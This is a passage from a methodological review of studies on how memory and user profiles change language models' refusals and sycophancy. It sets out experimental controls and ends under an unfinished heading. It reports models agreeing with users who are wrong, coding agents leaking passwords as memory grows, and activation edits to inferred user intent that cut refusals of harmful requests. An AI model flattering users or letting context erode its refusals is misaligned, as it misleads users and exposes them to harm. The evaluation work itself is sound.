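They tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on invented emails from a medical practice and a university registrar. On the invented emails, q reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that store a lot and search it broadly, but stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that uses only recent interactions. Shuffling the interactions weakened the rise in q for some designs but did not remove it, so the accumulated content matters more than its order.

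The trend with memory size is better evidence than the rates themselves. The measure counts messages that memory made unsafe but does not subtract those that memory made safe, so random variation between runs can only raise it. The judge also made more mistakes with memory present, wrongly flagging 16.5% of safe answers with memory and 4.5% of those without in a sample checked by humans. Humans agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases it labeled as memory-induced. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call their rates an upper bound and argue that these errors do not grow with the size of the memory, so they can't produce the trend.

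Frozen memories rule out changes in the messages, but not the effect of adding text, because the comparison run has no memory text. A second experiment, by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, comes closer to a placebo control. They gave coding agents a fixed note about a routine task, such as a health check that exposes passwords when the agent runs it. They then added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated developer conversations to the memory and checked whether the passwords leaked. Leaks became more common as the added text got longer in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's leak rate leveled off at 10% (2 of 20 tasks) on one platform and reached 30% (6 of 20) on the other.

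Here the risky note stays the same and only the surrounding text grows, unlike in the PS-Bench volume test. But the added conversations were about configurations, services and environment variables. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that such talk makes handling passwords seem routine, and that a longer memory also draws attention away from safety instructions. Comparing these conversations with equally long ones about cooking would show how much the topic and the length each contribute.

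## Agreement with the user: real histories, synthetic conversations and mismatched profiles

Guo and colleagues had no control with irrelevant memories of matching length. Two other studies ran controls of that kind, but they measured excessive agreement with the user, not refusal. One counted answers that found no fault with a user who was in the wrong, and the other counted inappropriate agreement as defined earlier.

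The effects in these studies might not carry over to refusals, even in direction. A more agreeable model could refuse fewer harmful requests, or it could refuse just as many while flattering the user. The studies are useful here for their designs. Between them, they compare answers to the same questions when the preceding text is the user's own, a stranger's profile, a stranger's conversation or text with no user in it, which no refusal study described so far has done. They also reach opposite conclusions about text with no user in it, which matters when choosing filler.

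### Ten disputes and 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 students at American colleges a chatbot to use for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask an assistant like ChatGPT. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Students sent 90 messages on average, on topics such as data analysis, recipes and budgeting. The conversations averaged 34,416 tokens and ranged from 4,379 to 116,129.

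The test questions came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. Jain and colleagues chose ten posts in which the forum had decided against the poster. They had ChatGPT rewrite each one as a short question that any student might ask, ending in some version of "Was I wrong?" Models answered in 75 words or fewer. Another model, GPT-4o, judged an answer excessively agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

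An answer with even one mild reservation doesn't count. However, the forum's verdict may no longer apply to the rewritten questions. One question is about declining to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend and his sister, and another is about wanting some quiet after work while a friend's guests stay until 7 p.m. A model that sides with the user there could be giving a fair answer. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it matters less for comparing contexts, since the ten questions stay the same.

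Five models answered the questions with no added text and after three kinds of context:

- a synthetic conversation, which Jain and colleagues made by joining random exchanges from UltraChat, a dataset of short ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks, until the result was as long as one student's real conversation
- the student's real conversation with the chatbot
- a memory profile, a summary of the student's personality in at most 20 sentences, which a model had extracted from the real conversation

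The synthetic conversation is filler text matched in length to each student's history. The table gives the share of answers that found no fault without context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of context. An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Own conversation | Memory profile |
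|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |

Jain and colleagues report these changes with a percent sign, as in "+45%" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they are percentage points, because they are coefficients from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini therefore went from 30% to roughly 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to 43.5%.

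The columns are also hard to compare because their regressions have different terms. The regressions for the real conversations and the memory profiles include extra terms for participants who were male, liberal, or both, and, for two models, a rating of how well the model understood the participant's personality. The printed changes in those columns apply to someone with a zero on every extra term, such as a woman with moderate or conservative politics. The synthetic-conversation column has no extra terms, so its changes apply to all participants.

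Of the 38 participants, 19 were men, 17 were liberal, and 6 were both. Weighting the extra terms by those shares gives the average change for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, the two models with neither the personality rating nor missing data. Gemini's rise was 10.0 points with the real conversation and 42.0 with the memory profile, while GPT 5.1's was 1.9 points with the conversation and 5.9 with the profile. Jain and colleagues conclude that neither kind of user context changed GPT 5.1 significantly, but a second regression in their appendix, which covers all the contexts at once, shows a significant 5.8-point rise with a memory profile.

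### What remains after the synthetic conversation

The length-matched synthetic conversation raised Gemini's agreement by 9.2 points and the real one raised it by 10.0, so the user-specific effect is less than one point. For GPT 5.1, the synthetic conversation lowered agreement by 8.8 points and the real one raised it by 1.9, so the user-specific effect is nearly 11 points.

The user's history appears to affect Gemini but not GPT 5.1 when the baseline is an empty prompt, and the reverse when the baseline is synthetic text of the same length. In their main text, Jain and colleagues list the three models that became more agreeable with synthetic text but don't discuss GPT 5.1's drop in agreement. They also don't report a direct test of real against synthetic conversations, so the differences between the two have no confidence intervals.

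The Llama 4 Scout figures are the least reliable in the table. The model produced gibberish with many long contexts, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". Jain and colleagues removed those contexts by hand, which left 17 of the 38 synthetic conversations and 23 of the real ones, so the 15.2 and 24.7 points come from different sets of contexts. A model close to producing gibberish may also write simpler answers and omit the reservation that would have kept an answer from counting as agreement. If so, some of the 15.2-point rise reflects lost ability, as in Hadeliya and colleagues' padded agent tasks.

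Ten questions is also very few. For Claude Sonnet 4, a regression that contains only the question and a marker for synthetic text accounts for 75% of the variation in agreement, and the marker contributes almost nothing, so Claude's verdict depended mostly on which dispute it was reading. With ten questions, a single one that moves from "always finds fault" to "never finds fault" shifts the overall rate by ten points, about as much as Gemini's rate changed with synthetic text. The standard errors describe variation between participants, so they don't measure how much the results would change with ten other disputes.

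The study also tested whether models slant political explanations toward the user's views, with participants rating the slant on a four-point scale. On average, the real conversation made no significant difference to the ratings, but it did when the model had guessed the participant's politics well. Each step up in the accuracy of the guess was associated with a rise of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. This is better evidence that content matters than anything in the advice test. However, the political test had no synthetic condition, and although participants rated the answers with and without context differently in 48% of pairs, the study did not measure how often they would rate two context-free answers differently.

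### A memory profile with no control of its own

The memory profile had by far the largest effects and is the only condition without a placebo. The synthetic conversation can't serve as one because it is tens of thousands of tokens long, while the profile has at most 20 sentences.

The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to extract the user's key personality traits, review the dialogue and use both to formulate a response. Jain and colleagues say such instructions might influence agreement more than the user's context does. A frame-only control, with the same prompt and an empty memory, would have tested this.

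The content of the profiles may also matter, because the model that wrote them had to record personality rather than facts such as a job or an allergy. Jain and colleagues separately asked models to guess participants' personalities, and the examples they print are complimentary: thoughtful, detail-oriented, diplomatic, inclined to fairness in personal conflicts. A model may be more likely to side with a user in a dispute after reading that they handle conflict fairly. Putting another student's profile in the same prompt would test whether any complimentary description has the same effect.

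*Memadapter* (2026) instead infers the cause from the wrong answers. On test items for which the retrieved memories were both true and relevant, accuracy was 96.0% without memory and 77.3% with it. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% became wrong with it, and all of these followed the memory. The researchers conclude that the drop came from the memory and not merely from the added context.

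That is decent evidence, since a model that was only distracted should make some errors unrelated to the memory. Its strength depends on the items. If an item has only one tempting wrong answer and the memory points to it, any error will appear to follow the memory. An irrelevant memory of the same length would settle the matter by showing how many answers change when the memory doesn't favor any of them. Refusal tests need this control more, because a bare refusal doesn't show which part of the prompt caused it, unless the model happens to mention the memory.

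### Thirteen versions of the same prompt

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta ran the study mentioned earlier, in which a profile's effect shrank as other text came between it and the question. Their full design has 13 conditions and is closer to a complete set of controls than any other design covered here.

The users come from PersonaMem-v2, a public dataset of 1,000 fictional people with profiles and chat histories. To write new test messages, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a user's profile and told it to find an attribute that would make disagreement feel difficult, then to write a message in that person's voice with one false, harmful or distorted claim. In one message, a high school student is building a college essay around a statistic about student housing and mental health crises. The evidence doesn't support the statistic, the deadline is three days away, and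 the student asks, "Am I on the right track with this approach?"

There are 3,298 such messages from 953 users, about facts, moral questions, the users' beliefs about themselves, their own work, and the nature of AI. A grading model marked each answer for inappropriate agreement. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 answers. In the other 24, the grader marked inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so the absolute rates are probably a little high.

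Fourteen models answered every message in every condition, apart from a few missing outputs. With no added text, they agreed inappropriately with about 22% of messages on average. The table covers 12 of the 13 conditions, and its figures are in percentage points. The conversations are all about 32,000 tokens long. The profile is one paragraph in the system prompt, before any conversation.

| Conversation before the message | Change from no context, without a profile | Further change from adding the user's profile |
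|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | +7.0 |
| Science, math and coding questions | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The user's own | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different user's | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| About half the user's own, the rest science | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| About a tenth the user's own, the rest science | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The remaining condition, a mismatched profile with no conversation, raised the rate by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to +0.77), so it may have had no effect.

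### The wrong person's profile

For each invented user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the mismatched profile from another invented user who differed as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race or ethnicity. The user's own profile had an effect of 6.97 points and the mismatched profile had an effect of 0.35, so about 6.6 points were specific to the user.

Mismatched profiles are the strictest control on profile text in either study. The matched and mismatched profiles came from the same dataset, so they had the same format, a similar length and the same place in the system prompt. They would also contain similar remarks about how a person likes to be treated. Some profiles include the remark that the user "finds disagreement uncomfortable", which is close to an instruction to agree. If remarks like that were enough to raise agreement, the mismatched profiles should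 have raised it too.

The remainder still doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the user. Claude wrote every message in the matched user's voice and around one of that user's attributes, so a mismatched profile differs in topic as well as owner, a problem discussed in the next section. It can also contradict the message, for example if the high school student's message is paired with a retired engineer's profile. The near-zero result could then combine a small rise from having any profile with a small drop from the contradiction. Choosing the most dissimilar person makes such contradictions more likely than choosing a random one.

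The matched profile describes the attribute that the message was written to exploit, which makes it easier for the model to treat the claim as plausible or the correction as rude. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their effects probably overstate what happens with real users, who give sparser signals about themselves.

Unlike the average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate did rise with a mismatched profile. It was 24.3% with no profile, 27.3% with a mismatched one and 33.6% with the matched one, so about a third of the rise also appeared with the mismatched profile. The other 13 models averaged 21.4% with no profile and 21.5% with a mismatched one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that individual models moved by different amounts and in different directions, but they consider the figures for individual models too imprecise to interpret.

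With the matched profile, all 14 models became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Opus had a baseline rate of inappropriate agreement of only about 0.2%. Every model also moved toward the user on a finer scale that runs from strong challenge to explicit validation, so a model can challenge users less without being counted as agreeing on the yes-or-no measure.

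### The wrong person's conversation

A different user's chat history raised inappropriate agreement by 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for the user's own. The difference is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of control. With a different user's conversation as the placebo, the user's own history has a remainder of −0.5 points, and a tester would conclude that knowing the user does nothing or helps a little. With the science conversation as the placebo, the remainder is +3.2 points, and the tester would conclude that the user's history makes the model more agreeable. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the effect of whose chat the model reads, while the second measures the effect of reading any personal chat.

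When only about a tenth of the conversation was the user's own, agreement was 3.8 points higher than with science text alone, and raising that share to half made no further detectable difference. The three nonzero shares tested can't show whether the effect rises steeply below a tenth or appears in full with the first personal message.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the effect to "personalized social content". The personal histories include emails, therapy-like consultations, social media posts and creative writing. They also contain more messages than the science text, 226 on average against 89, at the same number of tokens. They give the model a long record of helping someone with private matters, which might make it less likely to correct them bluntly on any topic. Impersonal small talk split into 226 messages would help separate the effect of personal subject matter from the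 effect of the number of messages.

Every kind of conversation weakened the profile's effect when it came between the profile and the message (last column of the table). Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the conversation may put the profile too far from the message, or may already convey what the profile contains.

The mixed conditions give some support to both explanations. Science text, which conveys nothing about the user, cut the profile's effect by 44%. A conversation that was one-tenth the user's own cut it much more, to 2.0 points, almost as far as the full personal history did. But another user's conversation, which can't have conveyed the contents of the profile, also cut it to 2.8 points. Perhaps personal chat of any kind produces part of the same effect, leaving less for the profile to add. A sham profile's effect will probably also depend on how much text separates it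 from the request.

### Why the studies disagree about text with no user in it

Jain and colleagues found that synthetic conversation made three of five models more agreeable. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), Shomik Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long conversation about science lowered agreement by 1.45 points, and concluded that long context in general is not the source of the risk.

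Part of the disagreement disappears when the models are considered individually instead of averaged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't list the science conversation's effect for each model, but it can be bounded using their other figures. GPT-4o Mini agreed inappropriately with 41% of messages when given no context and 57% after the user's own conversation, a rise of 16 points. For all 14 models, the rate after the user's own conversation was at most 10.5 points higher than after the science conversation. The science conversation must therefore have accounted for at least 5 of GPT-4o Mini's 16 points.

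The science text must have lowered Grok-4's agreement rate by about 7 points or more, because the rate fell by about 7.4 points after the user's own conversation, and no model's rate was more than 0.4 points lower with that conversation than with the science text. Some models became more agreeable after 32,000 tokens of math and code and others less so, so the average of −1.45 describes neither group. Jain and colleagues' five models also split, with Llama 4 Scout rising by 15.2 points and GPT 5.1 falling by 8.8. An average over a different set of models could easily have had the opposite sign.

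The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the student study, by Jain and colleagues, synthetic conversation made it 9.2 points more agreeable. In the Meta study, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the limits imply that the science conversation made it at least 4 points less agreeable. The studies also disagree about the effect of the user's own text. A real conversation raised the model's agreement by about 10 points in the student study, while the invented user's conversation lowered it by 5 points in the Meta study. A memory profile raised agreement by 42 points in the student study, and a matched profile raised it by about 2.4 points in the Meta study.

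Something other than the model must differ, and the filler is an obvious candidate. UltraChat consists of brief exchanges in which ChatGPT answers questions or drafts text on request, much like ordinary use of an assistant but without the personal details. The science conversation consists of problems from math and coding benchmarks, where an answer is right or wrong. After 89 messages of those, a model may be more likely to point out a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used one fixed block of this text for all 3,298 messages, so their −1.45 is the effect of that particular block. Jain and colleagues used up to 38 different synthetic conversations of widely varying length, but far fewer questions.

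In an experiment summarized in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Prasad (2026) ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that whether the filler conversation leaned toward agreement or correction affected sycophancy much more than its length did. Longer filler reliably raised sycophancy only in models with fewer than roughly 20 to 24 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion and showed the largest rise after synthetic text, fits that pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise doesn't fit, because that model is presumably much larger.

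The measures also differ. In the student study, an answer avoids the label if it hints at any fault, so the rate can rise because a model drops a polite caveat. Small changes in style, such as shorter and more decisive answers after hours of ChatGPT prose, could register as agreement. The Meta grader checks whether the model challenged a specific claim that needed challenging, which demands more of the answer and is easier to detect. That grader also receives the conversation before the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues hid the condition from the grader, but they acknowledge that the context could still influence its scores. That possibility is hard to dismiss for an effect as small as 1.45 points.

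The two studies used different filler, questions and grading, so they can't show which difference reversed the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers could find out by changing one part at a time. Putting UltraChat conversations before the Meta messages, and the math and coding block before the Reddit disputes, would separate the effect of the filler from that of the questions, using only existing text.

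## Replacing a user's history with someone else's

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study used a mismatched profile as an other-user control, and it barely changed agreement. A tester who swaps histories attributes any change in the answers to the change of user, but the swap also changes the topic.

Suppose a tester replaces a gardener's history with a soccer fan's, and the answers to gardening questions get worse. The model may have lost the gardener's personal preferences, or it may just have lost some useful text about gardening. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by measuring task accuracy and preferences between answers. None of the experiments below that swap histories or profiles measured refusals.

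### Similar to the request or similar to the user

*Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the effect of a history's topic from the effect of whose history it is. The researchers gave a small model one history item before each task, taken from either the user's own history or other people's, and chosen either at random or for its similarity to the request. They tested six tasks from LaMP, a public personalization benchmark. Similar items from the user's own history helped on almost every task. Similar items from other people helped with tagging movies and writing titles for research papers, but on the other four tasks (choosing citations, rating products, writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets) they made results worse than giving no item. Wu and colleagues concluded that information about the person matters more than similarity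 to the request.

Most people have subjects they keep returning to, and a single replacement item chosen to fit one request doesn't reproduce that mix. This design therefore attributes the effect of a user's usual subjects to the user. If the replacement history had the same mix of subjects, that effect would be attributed to topic instead, and the user-specific remainder would probably be smaller.

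### Closer and closer replacements

Romanova and colleagues tested this with replacements that resembled the user's real history more and more closely. Their model sorted 1,605 news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the user's history. They kept the language model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed and trained a smaller component that condensed each history into eight lists of numbers as input to it. They trained this component three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

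The usual control replaced each of the 323 users' histories with that of a random other user. A stricter control used the history of a similar user. The strictest controls used synthetic histories, each made of six articles from other users that together resembled the real history as closely as possible. In one version, each article also had to be in the same category as the one it replaced.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Points below the user's own history |
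|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% | |
| Synthetic history, matched on category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Synthetic history, matched on text only | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's history | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| The user's own category labels, without the articles | 76.7% | 2.7 |
| A random user's category labels, without the articles | 68.0% | 11.4 |

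Most of the 10.1-point gap between the user's own history and a random user's can come from subject matter alone, so the gap is not strong evidence that the model uses information about the individual. When Romanova and colleagues reduced each history to the names of its six categories, the user's own labels still outperformed a random user's by 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap. The user's own history outperformed synthetic histories matched on category and text by only 0.9 points.

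Showing the user's own history instead of hiding it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on the 850 articles whose category appeared in that history, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the other 755. So the history mostly helped as a hint about which categories were likely. A similar user's history could provide the same hint, and sometimes a better one. On the 183 articles whose category appeared only in the similar user's history, accuracy was 4.6 points higher with that history than with the user's own.

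It is unclear whether even the last 0.9 points are specific to the user. One estimate of the uncertainty gives a range of 0.1 to 1.8 points, and another, based only on the three training runs, gives −0.3 to 2.1. The result also depends on how the researchers built the replacement history. When they measured text similarity with a different model, the gap for histories matched on text alone was 1.7 points instead of 1.2.

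Controlling for a closely matched history can also remove too much, because people who write similar articles may share preferences as well as subjects. The synthetic history may therefore contain some of what makes the user distinctive. It also combines articles from about six people, so it may not read like one person's history. Romanova and colleagues say that their controls can't separate identity from coherence or shared preferences.

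Partial swaps had surprisingly little effect. Replacing one or two of the six articles with a random user's lowered the score by at most 0.2 points, and replacing three lowered it by 1.7. Most of the drop came from replacing the last three. A tester who swaps one memory out of several could therefore find no effect, even if swapping all of them would change the results a lot.

A tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect, but the researchers found almost the same concentration when they simulated users who all had the same underlying effect. Each user had only about five test articles, so chance alone made some look very sensitive to the swap. A refusal test with five requests per user would have the same problem if it tried to identify which users personalization puts at risk.

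### Users the model had not trained on

All 323 users also appeared in the training data, so the model could have learned something about them before the test. To check this, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time and tested on both. The table shows how many points the user's own history gained over each alternative, with 95% intervals in brackets.

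| Alternative to the user's own history | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic history, matched on category and text | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| History hidden during the test | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

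For new users, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was not distinguishable from zero, although it could be as large as about two points. Each model also trained on only half the users, which may have made it worse at using any history.

A random user's history lowered new users' scores by 7.9 points, even though their own history was barely better than none. The swap therefore mostly measured the harm done by the wrong history. In a refusal test, a stranger's profile could also raise or lower refusals, and the real profile would then look influential because its control was unusual.

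A small experiment with movie tags gave the opposite pattern. On users it had not trained on, the model scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 49.6% with a random user's history and 45.1% with the history hidden. A random user's history therefore produced about nine-tenths of the apparent gain from personalization. The experiment used a single training run, so small differences mean little.

On four other LaMP tasks, the user's own history and a random user's gave almost the same results, and the researchers did not build closer replacements for those tasks. Starting with a random swap makes sense because it is easy to do, and there is little to explain if it changes neither the average result nor the results on individual requests.

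### A model trained without history

Romanova and colleagues' second lesson is that the measured benefit of a user's history depends on the no-context baseline. When they hid the history from their trained model, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.5%, so the history seemed to add 4.8 points. But another model, which they trained without any history, scored 77.1%, and compared with that model the history added only 2.3 points.

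The other 2.6 points came from removing the history, because the first model had learned to rely on one and did badly without it. A model trained without histories also failed when the researchers gave it one. It ran category names together and produced no valid answers.

Most refusal tests use a fixed model, often a commercial one, and add the profile to the prompt as text. Comparing that model's behavior with and without the profile doesn't require a second model. Romanova and colleagues ran a version of their test this way, giving an untrained Qwen2.5-3B the histories as ordinary text. It scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. The order is the same as before, with a random user's history again scoring below no history.

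The second model, which is trained without memory, matters when a developer has trained an assistant on prompts that usually contain memories, because an empty memory may then be unusual enough to change the assistant's refusals. It also matters for claims about design choices, such as whether an assistant would be safer if its developer had never added memory. Suppose an assistant refuses 80% of harmful requests with its memory block and 90% without it, so memory seems to lower refusals by 10 percentage points. If the second model refuses 83%, leaving memory out of the product would have raised refusals by only 3 points.

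Text histories can also change the form of an answer. On a product rating task, the untrained model's average error rose from 0.75 stars with no history to 1.03 with the user's own history and 1.57 with a random user's. Most of the rise came from answers that weren't usable ratings. Among usable ratings, the error stayed between 0.67 and 0.72. Refusal testers should therefore report the share of unusable answers for each condition, including the swapped one.

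### A scrambled profile

A profile that contains no topics avoids part of the problem. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used short descriptions of people who use a Chinese AI assistant, covering their age, life stage, region, schooling, phone price, how heavily they use AI, and how often they like or dislike answers. Seven assistants answered 1,000 requests with and without the description, and an evaluator model trained on real users' choices picked the better answer.

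When the evaluator couldn't see the user's description, it preferred the answer written without that description in 62.5% of comparisons. When it could see the description, the rate fell to 54.8%. The answers were identical in both cases, so the 7.7-point drop came entirely from showing the evaluator the description. Replacing the description with a scrambled one removed 57% of the drop, or about 4.4 points.

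Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from the match between user and description, not from the mere presence of profile text. This conclusion is too strong, because 43% of the shift remained after the descriptions were scrambled. Some of that may be accidental matching, since 65.6% of the users rarely or never rate answers and a scrambled description could easily match them on that detail. The rest may come from having any description at all. The share of the shift that depended on the right description ranged from 66% for users who often rate answers both up and down to 34% for users who almost never rate them.

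In a second test, the evaluator predicted which of two answers a real user had preferred. A description with no meaningful content changed its accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven details changed it by 7.3. An uninformative description and a wrong one are therefore very different controls, even in the same place in the prompt.

If the judge model that labels refusals can read the user's profile, some of the measured effect may come from the judge. The tester can hide the profile from the judge or swap it for another user's in the judge's prompt as well.

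### Checking the match

A tester who claims to have matched two histories should show how close the match is. Liu and colleagues did this for the matching procedure described earlier, which pairs each item in a user's history with similar items from other people. They compared the user's own items with five replacements. They measured gain as how much a profile raised the log-probability, per token, that the model assigned to the correct answer. The last column shows imbalance, the average difference in standard deviations between the original and replacement items on features such as length.

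| What the model received | Gain over no profile | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own items | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matched items from other users | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Items with the user's actions shuffled | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| Items with their owners reassigned | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Items from random other users | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 0.191 |

The user-specific remainder is 0.029 when random other users are the control and 0.017 when matched items are, so the random control overstated it by about 70%. Random items differed from the originals by 0.18 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.04 for matched items (see the imbalance column), which helps explain the overstatement.

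The control that reassigns owners is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues say it changes who owns each item but keeps the contents, to check that the matching procedure doesn't create an effect by itself. If the model had received the same text, its gain should have stayed at 0.041, but it fell to 0.011. The reassignment must have changed what the model read, so it doesn't work as a check on the matching procedure.

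Liu and colleagues found three acceptable matches for 87.5% of the items in their audit and excluded the rest from the comparison. The excluded items are probably the most unusual ones, which may also be the most informative about a user. In a refusal test, they could include the rare job or illness that makes a request look different. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the items they could match and make no causal claim about user identity.

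### Which topics to match for a harmful request

Topic is a confound when measuring a user's effect on news categorization, but it may be the cause under study when the request is harmful. In Guo and colleagues' tests, attack success rose mainly where the theme of a user's memories matched the type of harm. If a tester replaces the memories of Audrey, the hiker in their example, with another hiker's, both sets make the request seem innocent for the same reason, so the difference in refusals will be close to zero. The tester might then conclude that memories are harmless, even though any hiker's memories would have weakened the refusal.

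The features that most need attention are those that change what the model infers about the user's purpose. Earlier evidence showed that such inferences predict refusals, and Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether they also cause refusals. They trained a small component to condense a model's activations into 128 numbers representing its beliefs about the user, and to write edited beliefs back into the model. On the same set of harmful requests, shifting Llama-3.1-8B's belief about the user's intent from adversarial to benign cut refusals from 98% to 62%. Changing the user's inferred gender had about the same effect as a random change of equal size.

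This suggests that a replacement profile needs to match the real one in apparent intent more than in gender. But the evidence covers only one model and one unrelated trait, and editing activations may affect a model more than any profile can. In the same model, editing one belief changed answers about the intended trait 78% of the time, but it also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time.

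Holmov and colleagues also found that, inside the models, the direction for benign intent nearly coincides with the directions for trusting AI, tolerating its mistakes and having a friendly style. Replacing a user's history with that of a curt or hostile person (the donor) might therefore change refusals, even if both people write about the same subjects. This is why it matters to match the donor's tone to the user's, though doing so doesn't remove the effect of topic.

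The subjects a history covers need a different rule, because their importance depends on the request. A chemist's history could explain a question about toxins but not one about tax fraud. Money trouble could make a request for help with fraud look like desperation. The tester should list the subjects that might explain each request, then include them in one control and leave them out of another. Subjects that explain nothing, such as a taste in music, don't need to match the user's, but they should vary from donor to donor.

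If an assistant retrieves memories and the tester swaps the whole memory store, the system will search the donor's store for the items closest to the request. For a question about fire, it may find the donor's one camping trip, so the control will partly match the topic. The tester can avoid this by swapping the memories after retrieval, using items the system retrieved from the donor's store for a different request. Testers need to report which method they used, because swapping the whole store leaves part of the topic in place, while swapping after retrieval removes most of it.

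The best approach is to run both controls. Write R(other topic) for the refusal rate with a donor whose history doesn't explain the request and R(same topic) for the rate with a donor whose history does. Then:

R(real) − R(none) = [R(other topic) − R(none)] + [R(same topic) − R(other topic)] + [R(real) − R(same topic)]

Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests with no memories, 87% with a pianist's memories, 76% with another hiker's and 75% with Audrey's. Having any memories lowers refusals by 3 points, having memories about hiking lowers them by another 11, and having Audrey's own lowers them by 1 more. A tester who compared Audrey's memories only with the other hiker's would see a 1-point drop and miss nearly all of the danger. A tester who compared them only with the pianist's would see a 12-point drop and could wrongly attribute it to the model knowing Audrey.

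A tester can also measure the effect of topic without deciding how similar two people are. For example, the tester could run two sets of requests, one about toxins and one about tax fraud, once with a chemist's memories and once with an accountant's. Subtracting the average refusal rate of the swapped pairs from that of the matching pairs estimates how much a matching topic changes refusals. Every history and every request appears once in each average, so general differences in tone, length or severity largely cancel out. The result can't show whether this chemist's memories have a different effect from another chemist's.

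## Building a sham profile for a refusal test

A tester who writes a sham profile can choose its subjects, tone and length to match the real profile, whereas another user's memories come with all three already set. But the match depends on the tester's guesses about which features matter, so a good test uses several shams and reports how much their results differ.

The procedure has eight steps:

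1. Fix the template, the profile's position in the prompt and every model setting.
2. Write the real profile, or copy it from the product, and mark the facts whose effect is in question.
3. Write at least five shams with the same token count, format, tone, number of facts and degree of self-disclosure.
4. Check each sham for subjects close to the requests, and rewrite any that come too close.
5. Write down the planned comparisons before looking at any results.
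6. Run every request several times with no context, with the frame only, with each sham and with the real profile.
7. Give the answers to a judge that cannot see the profile.
8. Report refusals of harmful and benign requests separately, and print each sham's rate as well as the average.

### The same wrapper for every condition

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, every memory, including the placebo about a houseplant, sat between the same pair of tags in a hidden message directly before the question. The memory appeared once in every request, and the agent couldn't edit it. The software also saved the exact text sent to the model, so a tester can check the wrapper. The software can run the conditions in random order, so that a provider's model update halfway through doesn't affect one condition more than the others.

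*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tested whether a model answered better with a block of reference text in its prompt. In the live system, the wrapper told the model to ignore the block where it wasn't relevant, but the control blocks came without that instruction. A difference between live and control answers could therefore come from the wrapper alone. This mismatch would be a bigger problem in a refusal test, because a sham is deliberately irrelevant. If the product tells the model to ignore irrelevant memories, the sham's wrapper should include the same instruction.

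For the no-context baseline, Weidener and colleagues left out the system prompt entirely instead of sending an empty one. An empty profile box under the heading "About the user" is a frame-only control, not a baseline. The most realistic frame-only prompt is the one the product sends for a new user with no saved details.

A profile containing only a name is an easy condition to add. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on models and found that assigning either of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with assigning none. The study couldn't separate the effect of the personas' traits from the effect of being assigned any role, and it suggests adding a bare name as a control. A name still hints at gender and background, so this condition also carries some content.

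### A profile and its sham

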